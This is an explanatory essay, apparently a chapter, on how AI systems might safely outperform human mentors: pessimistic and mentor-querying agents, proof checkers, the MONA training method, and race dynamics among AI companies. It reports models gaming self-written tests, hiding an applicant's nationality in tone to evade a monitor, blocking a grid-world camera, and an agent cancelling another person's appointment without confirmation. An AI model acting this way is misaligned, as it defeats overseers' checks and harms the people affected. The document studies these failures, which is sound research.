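The safety proof uses twins again, this time to protect people. For any event that has never happened, the true world has a twin that works the same way until the event occurs and gives no reward from then on. The data can't rule out this twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, as long as a program could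 recognize it within certain limits on time and memory.

The probability that the agent ever causes such an event on its own is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where β is the degree of pessimism, w is the weight the agent first gives to the true world, and c is how plausible the twin is compared with the true world. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, a 95 percent pessimistic agent has a bound of 500, which is useless for a probability. Reducing the bound to 1 percent takes 99.9999 percent pessimism.

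The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. A cure that nobody has tried is as unprecedented as a new kind of accident, so the agent leaves both to the mentor. Premise 2 of the cap argument is therefore largely correct about this design for steps that are new in kind. The agent can still outperform the mentor by making better use of what she already does. Suppose she averages 0.75 points by flipping a coin between an action worth 1 point and one worth 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

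They also prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The proofs don't establish how long either takes, and the agent can be computed only with very simple models of the world. Applying pessimism to the score alone is easier. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained against a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, despite moving far from its reference model.

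### A mentor who is always safe and sometimes right

Kosoy assumes more about the mentor and gets a stronger result. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every situation she must have at least a small probability of taking the action that is best in the long run. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds and how the mentor behaves. It repeatedly picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

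Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent can safely take it, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise the mentor acts instead, and the agent learns from what she does.

Given enough time, the agent's performance approaches the best possible, even if the mentor's average performance is poor. Suppose Ana chooses at random among 100 safe protocols, one of which works 90 percent of the time and the others 30 percent. She succeeds 30.6 percent of the time, while the agent's success rate approaches 90 percent. The agent learns which protocol is best by seeing the results, and always choosing it is safe because every protocol Ana uses is safe. This choice moves the agent 4.6 nats from Ana on each decision.

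The guarantee needs a lot of time, though. Making the agent's horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the bound on its shortfall to a tenth and multiplies the number of questions it asks by about ten. Considering a hundred times as many hypotheses raises the bound at least a thousandfold, and no short list of hypotheses could describe a real laboratory.

The safety check also works only if Ana's probability of entering a trap is exactly zero. If she has a one-in-a-billion chance of absentmindedly pressing the wrong button, pressing it counts as an action she "would sometimes take", and the check no longer stops the agent from pressing it whenever the score favors doing so.

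### Recognizing familiar situations

Kosoy's agent can in principle meet every situation on its list, but in a real laboratory no situation recurs exactly. The agent has to judge whether an earlier answer applies to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues make this possible by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. If Ana's action was safe in one situation, the risk of repeating it in another rises at most in proportion to the distance between them.

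Their agent predicts what the mentor would do. It takes that action if the mentor has already demonstrated it in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. They prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even when mistakes are permanent, and that it asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions.

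Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, if similarity is the only assumption, there are cases where any agent must either keep asking a human mentor for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The positive results also require the mentor's behavior to follow a rule simple enough for a machine to learn.

Even then, the number of questions depends heavily on how many features it takes to describe a situation. Over T steps with n features, the bounds on the number of questions and on the total reward lost both grow in proportion to

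$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The table shows this calculation for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. "Similar enough" is a distance, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1.

| | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Similar enough to a past question | within 0.001 | within 0.28 |
| Past questions needed to cover all situations | 1,000 | 285,000 |
| Total questions in a million steps | 31,600 | 534,000 |
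| Steps until the agent asks about only a tenth of decisions | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |

With one feature, such as temperature, the agent asks for help on about 3 percent of its decisions. With ten, it asks on more than half, and it also has to treat rather different situations as similar. Temperature, cell type, culture age, reagent batch and a few equipment details would already make ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that with many features, the bounds barely improve on asking every time. They expect that starting from existing records could help considerably, because the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation herself. The agent also needs a perfect measure of distance between situations, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

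### What each design guarantees

| Design | Guaranteed performance | Room to exceed the mentor | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator using lowest estimates | Converges to the mentor's behavior | None | A correct model of the mentor is among its hypotheses |
| Pessimistic agent | At least the mentor's, eventually | Some, mostly through acts with a precedent | Correct models of the world and the mentor are among its hypotheses |
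| Kosoy's agent | Close to the best possible, over a long horizon | Up to the best possible | The mentor is always safe and sometimes takes the best action; finitely many hypotheses |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Close to the mentor's | No means of finding improvements | Similar situations call for similar actions; the mentor's rule is learnable |

Only Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to do much better than its mentor, and that guarantee assumes coverage, meaning that the mentor sometimes takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues' agent never sees the reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so a flawed reward can't mislead it, but it also can't discover that another action would have worked better. The pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent pursue a reward, so they can still overuse a permitted action that earns a high reward for the wrong reason.

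### What mentors can judge, and how often

In all these designs the mentor shows what she would do herself and doesn't have to assess the agent's plan. This matters because, as the pessimistic agent's designers warn, a mentor may fail to recognize that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself.

But this limits how much the AI can learn from Ana about anything new. If it asks her about the unused instrument, she will probably leave it alone, and the AI will learn to do the same. If she guesses, the AI is no safer than if it had guessed itself. Asking solves the Heaven or Hell problem only when the mentor knows which action leads to which outcome. If no person understands a step, the options are to give it up or to find other evidence that it is safe.

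People's time is another limit. Suppose Ana makes 100 decisions a day, and the laboratory runs 1,000 copies of her at 50 times her speed. The copies make five million decisions a day, so asking about 1 percent of them would produce 50,000 questions. If Ana could answer 100 a day, the copies could ask about only one decision in 50,000. Under Plaut and colleagues' formula, the average rate of questions would take more than three billion years to fall that low, even with a single feature and with all the copies sharing her answers. A copy that waits five minutes for an answer also loses more than four hours of its own working time.

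Designers can reduce this burden by having the copies ask only about decisions that are both unfamiliar and hard to reverse. The copies would leave an unusual label on a tube for a later inspection, but they would ask before discarding the only sample. This saves Ana a lot of time if the AI can tell which actions are irreversible, which it may have to learn from her.

### Asking in practice

Developers already give agents ways to ask people questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well four leading models of early 2026 used them. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about one of the gaps. The table shows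 how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, had to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

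The agents had the skill to do most of the tasks but often didn't notice that they were missing information. The GPT models rarely asked for it and went ahead on assumptions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the missing details. That fell to 11 percent when it could read the task but couldn't explore the database. Designers therefore can't rely on collecting all the questions before the work starts.

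Newer models have since replaced all four, and it seems models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for asking about missing information while avoiding needless questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. But these tasks test whether an agent notices missing information, which is easier to check than whether it notices danger.

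*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that goes ahead despite doubts usually does so silently, so nobody gets a chance to step in before an irreversible act. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues (2025) report that language-model agents became safer when they could quit if unsure. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built test environments for a harder version of the problem, in which an agent trains without any expert and must then work out when to hand over control to one. None of these systems has the guarantees of the theoretical designs.

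An agent that learns to ask less can also stop asking when it should. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a scheduled job on a development computer. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead. The agent saved a note that it should not ask for confirmation before destructive or irreversible actions. An agent with this note was later asked to remove a duplicate booking, and in all ten runs it canceled an appointment without checking it. The appointment belonged to a different person and was the last one available before a deadline. Without the note, the agent checked the bookings, found that they were not duplicates, and canceled nothing in any of ten runs.

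## Departures guarded by checking the result

A mentor can help only with steps she understands. Designers can instead let an AI reason or search in ways no person would, and check the result before it takes effect. Suppose the laboratory wants to fit 200 experiments into eight incubators. An AI might find a schedule by a method none of the staff could follow, but a short program can confirm that no incubator is double-booked. The AI's KL divergence from the staff could be infinite without making the schedule less safe, because the assurance comes from the check.

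This works under three conditions:

1. The check is sound, meaning that bad results don't pass it.
2. The AI affects the world only through results that have passed.
3. People can undo the effects of a bad result that passes anyway.

The scheduling program would be unsound if it ignored that some cultures contaminate their neighbors. The AI would bypass the program if it could also change the incubators' settings. Even if the staff rewrite a bad schedule, they can't bring back a sample that died because of it.

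Harder tasks need a more reliable check. Suppose a check passes every good result and one bad result in 1,000. If half of the AI's attempts are good, only 0.1 percent of the results that pass are bad. If one attempt in 10,000 is good, 91 percent of the results that pass are bad. A check that works well for routine tasks can pass mostly bad results when the AI is attempting discoveries, where almost every attempt fails. This calculation also assumes that bad results pass only by luck, but an AI trained to pass the check will tend to produce the kinds of bad result that the check misses.

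### Hundreds of results in one day

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof as code. A part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of how anyone found the proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions at 63 percent and the number of problems tried at about 4,000. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

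These results show ability beyond the demonstrators, because the model solved problems that nobody had solved, including the mathematicians whose work it had learned from. In 2023 Cunningham had found no clear case of a language model beating whoever is best on each question, but this release contains a great many. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), one mathematician said, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," which is one of the highest honors in mathematics.

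It is much less clear how far the model's reasoning departs from human reasoning. OpenAI published reasoning summaries for only ten results. A finished proof shows little about the search behind it, and nobody outside the company can calculate how likely a mathematician would have been to try the same steps.

The proofs contain a lot of familiar material. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike. He called the solutions deeply creative. The model seems to have recombined known ideas from a wider range than one person usually covers, but this example doesn't rule out a very unusual search.

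OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. The harm was small because papers are easy to withdraw, but the episode shows how one unchecked error can spread to later work. Leech and colleagues point out that another major result, about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

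### What a proof checker guarantees

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. In his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how much this establishes. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, lists the four questions Buzzard asks about any such proof. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary words? Does the code compile? Does it prove that theorem and not some other one? And does the proof get through only because of a flaw in the kernel?

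The first question needs a human reader. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* has an example that amounts to "every prime number equal to 4 is odd." The kernel accepts a proof of this because no prime number equals 4, so there is nothing to check. A careless reader might take it for a proof that primes greater than 2 are odd.

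About 290 theorems in OpenAI's release came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

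Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. The quasi-Riemann paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition. So someone who can't follow the proof can still see exactly what it proves. This advantage shrinks when a statement needs many new definitions. Buzzard describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

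The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof passed Lean's checks by exploiting a bug. The developers issued a fix an hour after someone reported it, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A malicious program could have used the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). A separately written checker did not have this bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Using several checkers therefore helps less against an AI that is looking for flaws than against ordinary mistakes.

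The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November went through unusually thorough checks. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, reports that dozens of researchers independently compiled the proof's code and got identical proof files. They used two tools to confirm that the theorem was the standard Riemann hypothesis, then ran the proof through Lean's kernel and several other checkers. They had not yet done the same for the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which the code also covers.

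The four-page note released with the code doesn't explain the argument, but these checks mean mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true long before anyone understands why. For a proof, this is a nearly ideal example of departing from human methods safely. But the kernel only checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it could do harm. A correct proof that a common form of encryption is weak could help criminals, and nobody could take it back once it was public.

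### Test environments that leak

Checking a result can itself be risky. Compiling Lean code means running it, and Buzzard pointed out that AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. So when Anthropic asked him to look at 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written, he ran the code in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

Isolation is harder to maintain when the work involves the outside world. An AI can search for a proof in isolation, but an agent that books deliveries or fills in forms needs websites to practice on. Designers can build imitation websites, but an agent that can also reach the real ones may affect people before anyone reviews its actions.

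Suppose the laboratory tests an ordering agent on a copy of a supplier's website, but one link on the copy leads to the real site. A practice order for 500 liters of solvent then becomes a real order. Someone who reads the records a week later may find the mistake, but by then the solvent has arrived.

The laboratory's 1,000 fast copies of Ana make five million decisions a day, so even if only one decision in 100,000 reaches something real by mistake, there are 50 leaks a day. Cutting the connection removes this risk, but tests without live websites are less informative about how an agent will behave when it has access to them.

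### Tests that bad programs pass

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Software developers rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers. Passing ten tests shows that a program works on those ten inputs, but it may still fail on all the others.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, measured what happens when an AI helps write the tests its own work must pass. They trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on short programming problems. Gemini first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for each test the program passed.

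In one problem, the model must write a program that decides whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use such triangles, a program that always answers "yes" passes, even though each test is correct. The model learned this kind of trick under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its measured reward rose across ten training runs, while its programs did badly on a set of good tests that it never saw.

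The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have affected what it learned. They had also deliberately left a gap in the scoring, so the experiment shows that a model can find such a gap during training, but not how often real tests have one.

### Approving steps before seeing their results

Each stage of that trick looks acceptable on its own, because the tests are correct and the program passes them. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high score through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it because the agent gets credit for early steps that make later rewards easier to earn.

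Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval (MONA), removes that credit. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step led to. An agent trained this way gains nothing by setting up a later trick unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer.

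In the programming task, MONA used the same scores as ordinary training but stopped the reward for the finished program from influencing how the model wrote tests. The model earned less measured reward than it did with ordinary training, but its programs did better on separate tests.

In the second environment, the agent had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the nationality in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and skeptically for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent didn't use nationality, and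 it scored about as well as an agent can without it.

In the third, a grid world, an agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. Twenty extra steps would lose it 0.2 points, but the second box would earn it a whole one. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which brought it closer to learning to block the camera.

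MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three environments, but these are small tests that the researchers built to provoke it. They also note that MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that checks for the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Multi-step tricks return if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval of the rewritten loan applications on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its tone. So overseers must judge each step only by predicting its results, even when observing them would tell them more.

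MONA can still exceed its demonstrator. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer scores each step by how well the demonstrator would do from there, the agent does at least as well as the demonstrator. How much better it does depends on what the overseer can foresee. Suppose Ana's usual way of growing cells succeeds 60 percent of the time. A new way would succeed 90 percent of the time with a new analysis, but only 30 percent with her usual one. If she scores the new way by imagining herself finishing the project, the AI will never choose it. If she understands the new analysis and expects the AI to use it, she will approve the new way.

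This allows steps that no demonstrator would think of, as long as an overseer can recognize their value, and judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. But it probably rules out discoveries like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to experts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited. But they criticize the KL penalty because an action's distance from a reference is not directly related to how dangerous it is or how hard it is to supervise. An overseer can approve an untried step that is harmless and reject a familiar one that would do damage in a new setting.

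### Small changes with a review after each

People can also let an AI make one small change, review it, and have the AI start the next change from the approved version. A hundred approved changes that each raise the laboratory's output by 1 percent would multiply it by 2.7. No single change goes far beyond what the staff already do, but the final procedure may be one that none of them would have designed. The cap moves with each approved change, and people then judge the next change against the new version.

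Slow drift is hard to notice when each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the AI repeatedly proposes lowering the pass mark for a test by 1 percent, with a plausible reason each time. A reviewer who would reject a single cut of 40 percent might approve fifty small cuts that add up to the same change. Comparing every version with the original would expose the drift. A fixed limit on the total distance from the original would stop it, but would also bring back the cap.

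Reviewers make mistakes too. If one change in 50 is harmful and reviewers catch nine in ten of them, only one change in 500 is both harmful and approved. Over 500 changes, the chance that reviewers approve at least one harmful change is still 63 percent.

Some changes are harmful only in combination. The AI might sensibly propose that staff stop logging the temperature of an empty freezer. A year later it might propose storing irreplaceable samples there, which seems sensible to a reviewer who has forgotten that nobody is watching the temperature. MONA would remove a reason for an AI to set this up on purpose, but it could still happen by accident. Reviewers therefore need to examine the whole procedure from time to time, which gets harder as the procedure moves away from what they designed.

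Changes also become harder to undo over time. The staff can easily restore last week's protocol, but if 47 later changes depend on the third, reversing the third may break all of them, just as one sign error invalidated three manuscripts. Reviews protect best when each change gets a trial long enough for problems to appear before anyone builds on it, but such trials slow the whole process.

| Departure | Check | Condition most likely to fail | Evidence |
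|---|---|---|---|
| Proof found by any method | Proof checker, plus a person who reads the formal statement | Soundness, if the statement is not the intended one | In OpenAI's release, about 38 of 290 theorems with code lacked the main statement, according to Xena |
| Program written by any method | Software tests | Soundness, especially if the AI helps write the tests | Ten training runs by Farquhar and colleagues |
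| Free exploration in a test environment | Review before anything leaves the environment | Isolation | Arithmetic and an invented example only |
| Unusual plan made of approved steps | Overseer's prediction of each step's value | Soundness, if a single step can fool the overseer | Three small environments built by Farquhar and colleagues |
| Long series of small changes | Human review of each change | Reversibility, once later changes depend on earlier ones | Arithmetic and invented examples only |

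## Whether cautious agents would be outcompeted

Asking mentors, reviewing changes and checking results all take time, and each rules out some plans that would have succeeded. A rival that skips these steps may get ahead. The last premise of the cap argument is that such rivals will displace the restricted agent.

In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Paul Christiano said that competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason AI safety is a problem. He argued that most resources are still unclaimed, especially in space, so whoever develops technology faster ends up with a larger share even without a war. If everyone's property were completely secure, a careful person could ignore the race and go slowly. He added that people would rush even without rivals, because they want nicer things next year. He guessed that without competition the problem would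 be about a third as large.

Christiano also described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. The owner can approve the design, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Keeping an AI close to demonstrated behavior amounts to refusing such plans in advance, and the size of the loss depends on what they were worth. Christiano sees two possible solutions: competitors can agree to accept the same limits, or researchers can find methods that make safe systems as effective as the others.

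### Who pays for the accidents

Suppose a bold agent earns 100 per task and causes an accident in 1 percent of tasks, while a cautious agent earns 90 and causes an accident in 0.1 percent. If each accident costs the operator L, the bold agent is the better choice when

$$100-0.01L>90-0.001L,$$

which means when L is less than 10/0.009, or about 1,111.

| Cost of an accident to the operator | Bold agent, per task | Cautious agent, per task |
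|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1,111 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 |
| 20,000 | −100 | 70 |

Now suppose each accident does 5,000 of damage, but outsiders bear 4,500 of it. The operator earns 95 per task with the bold agent and 89.5 with the cautious one, so it picks the bold one. When everyone's losses are counted, the bold agent is worth 50 per task and the cautious one 85. An operator who chose the cautious agent out of conscience would earn less than rivals who used the bold one.

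Liability law can correct this by making the operator pay the whole 5,000, but only if the operator has the money. A company with assets of 1,000 can't lose more than that, so it still does better with the bold agent. Compulsory insurance deals with this problem. An insurer that covers all the damage has to charge at least 50 per task for the bold agent and 5 for the cautious one, so the operator keeps at most 50 per task with the bold agent and 85 with the cautious one.

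But the insurer has to be able to tell the agents apart. That is easy here, because a bold agent has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without an accident. If the accident rates were one in 100,000 and one in a million, the same test would take about 300,000 tasks. Insurers have no records for pricing a disaster that has never happened, and none could pay for a global one.

A regulator could instead ban any agent with an accident rate above 0.1 percent. Every operator would then earn 90 before accidents, and none would lose business by being careful. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) points out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

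Customers can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster, but others may discover this and refuse their products. If the bold agent's operator paid nothing for accidents but could lose its 100 in this way, the cautious agent's operator would earn more on average once the chance of exposure passed 10 percent per task.

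### Selection among AIs

Bold agents could spread even if no operator made these calculations. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection requires only variation, some way for traits to carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well individuals spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and make more copies of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favor systems that act with little supervision and pursue their own interests, even if nobody wants that result.

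Whether selection favors bold agents depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose agents multiply in proportion to what they earn, and 1 percent of them are bold at the start. If operators pay nothing for accidents, bold agents outnumber cautious ones after 44 rounds. If each accident costs its operator 2,000, a bold agent earns 80 and a cautious one 88, so selection favors caution. Even a population that started 99 percent bold would then be mostly cautious after 49 rounds.

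Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where outsiders bear the damage, or where hesitating is immediately fatal, as it can be in war. His proposals include limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Racing for a prize

In some contests, coming second is worth little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures enmity.

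Suppose nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if μ is at least en. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, where a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill.

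| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. Adding teams does too, except in some cases where each team knows only its own skill. Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, once the market passes a certain size, firms race even though the AI they are racing toward has a negative expected value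 for them.

But under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, teams take every precaution if μ is at least en, meaning that precautions reduce performance only a little compared with the differences in skill. For five teams with e = 1, the range of skill would have to be at least five times what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. So if staying close to demonstrations reduces performance only a little, a skilled team can do so and remain competitive.

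Safety breakthroughs don't always make an AI race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company can be safer at the same performance or perform better at the same level of risk. Competition pushes companies toward better performance, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

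The operator of a quantilizer would have the same choice. If a better reference distribution halved the chance of catastrophe, the operator could sample from the top 5 percent of plans instead of the top 10 and return to the old bound on risk. In Trager and colleagues' model, safety advances reliably reduce risk only when companies already perform about as well as they practically can.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable, and the firms hold back out of self-interest.

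For example, suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, and safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do. If the yearly risk of disaster while racing is constant, both firms earn more by keeping pace with safety research when that risk exceeds 10 percent. Either firm might still be tempted to pull ahead. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Knowledge about rivals therefore helps here, whereas it does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such knowledge can raise or lower the risk.

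A competitor that falls behind can also keep some chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. Each year of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that arrives a year after two evenly matched rivals still has a 17 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. If it arrives four years late, its chance is about 1 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they show why it matters how far behind a competitor falls.

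### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company loosening a safety commitment because of competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it didn't have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

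Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But it notes that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore acted on a prediction that caution would make it lose its place, which is weaker evidence than an actual loss. In announcing the February change, Anthropic (2026) also reported that it had, on its own and "at reasonable costs", introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, though it doubted that this would remain true for more capable models.

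In November, the Center for AI Safety gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement supports the claim that companies give up caution under pressure, but it doesn't measure what the company would have lost by keeping its promise. It also shows that breaking such a promise can damage a company's reputation.

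The faster AI progresses, the further a delay leaves a developer behind its rivals. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Another METR report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a developer is six months behind its rivals, the tasks its models can complete are less than a third as long. Restricting an AI that does research could also slow the development of every model it helps build.

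Other events of 2026 suggest that a company can exercise some caution and still compete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. Five days after the second pause ended, it released its 722 mathematics manuscripts. In Gan's model, an 11-day delay would cut a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3 to 32.7 percent. Short pauses therefore do little to reduce a company's chances, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a restriction that lasts for years.

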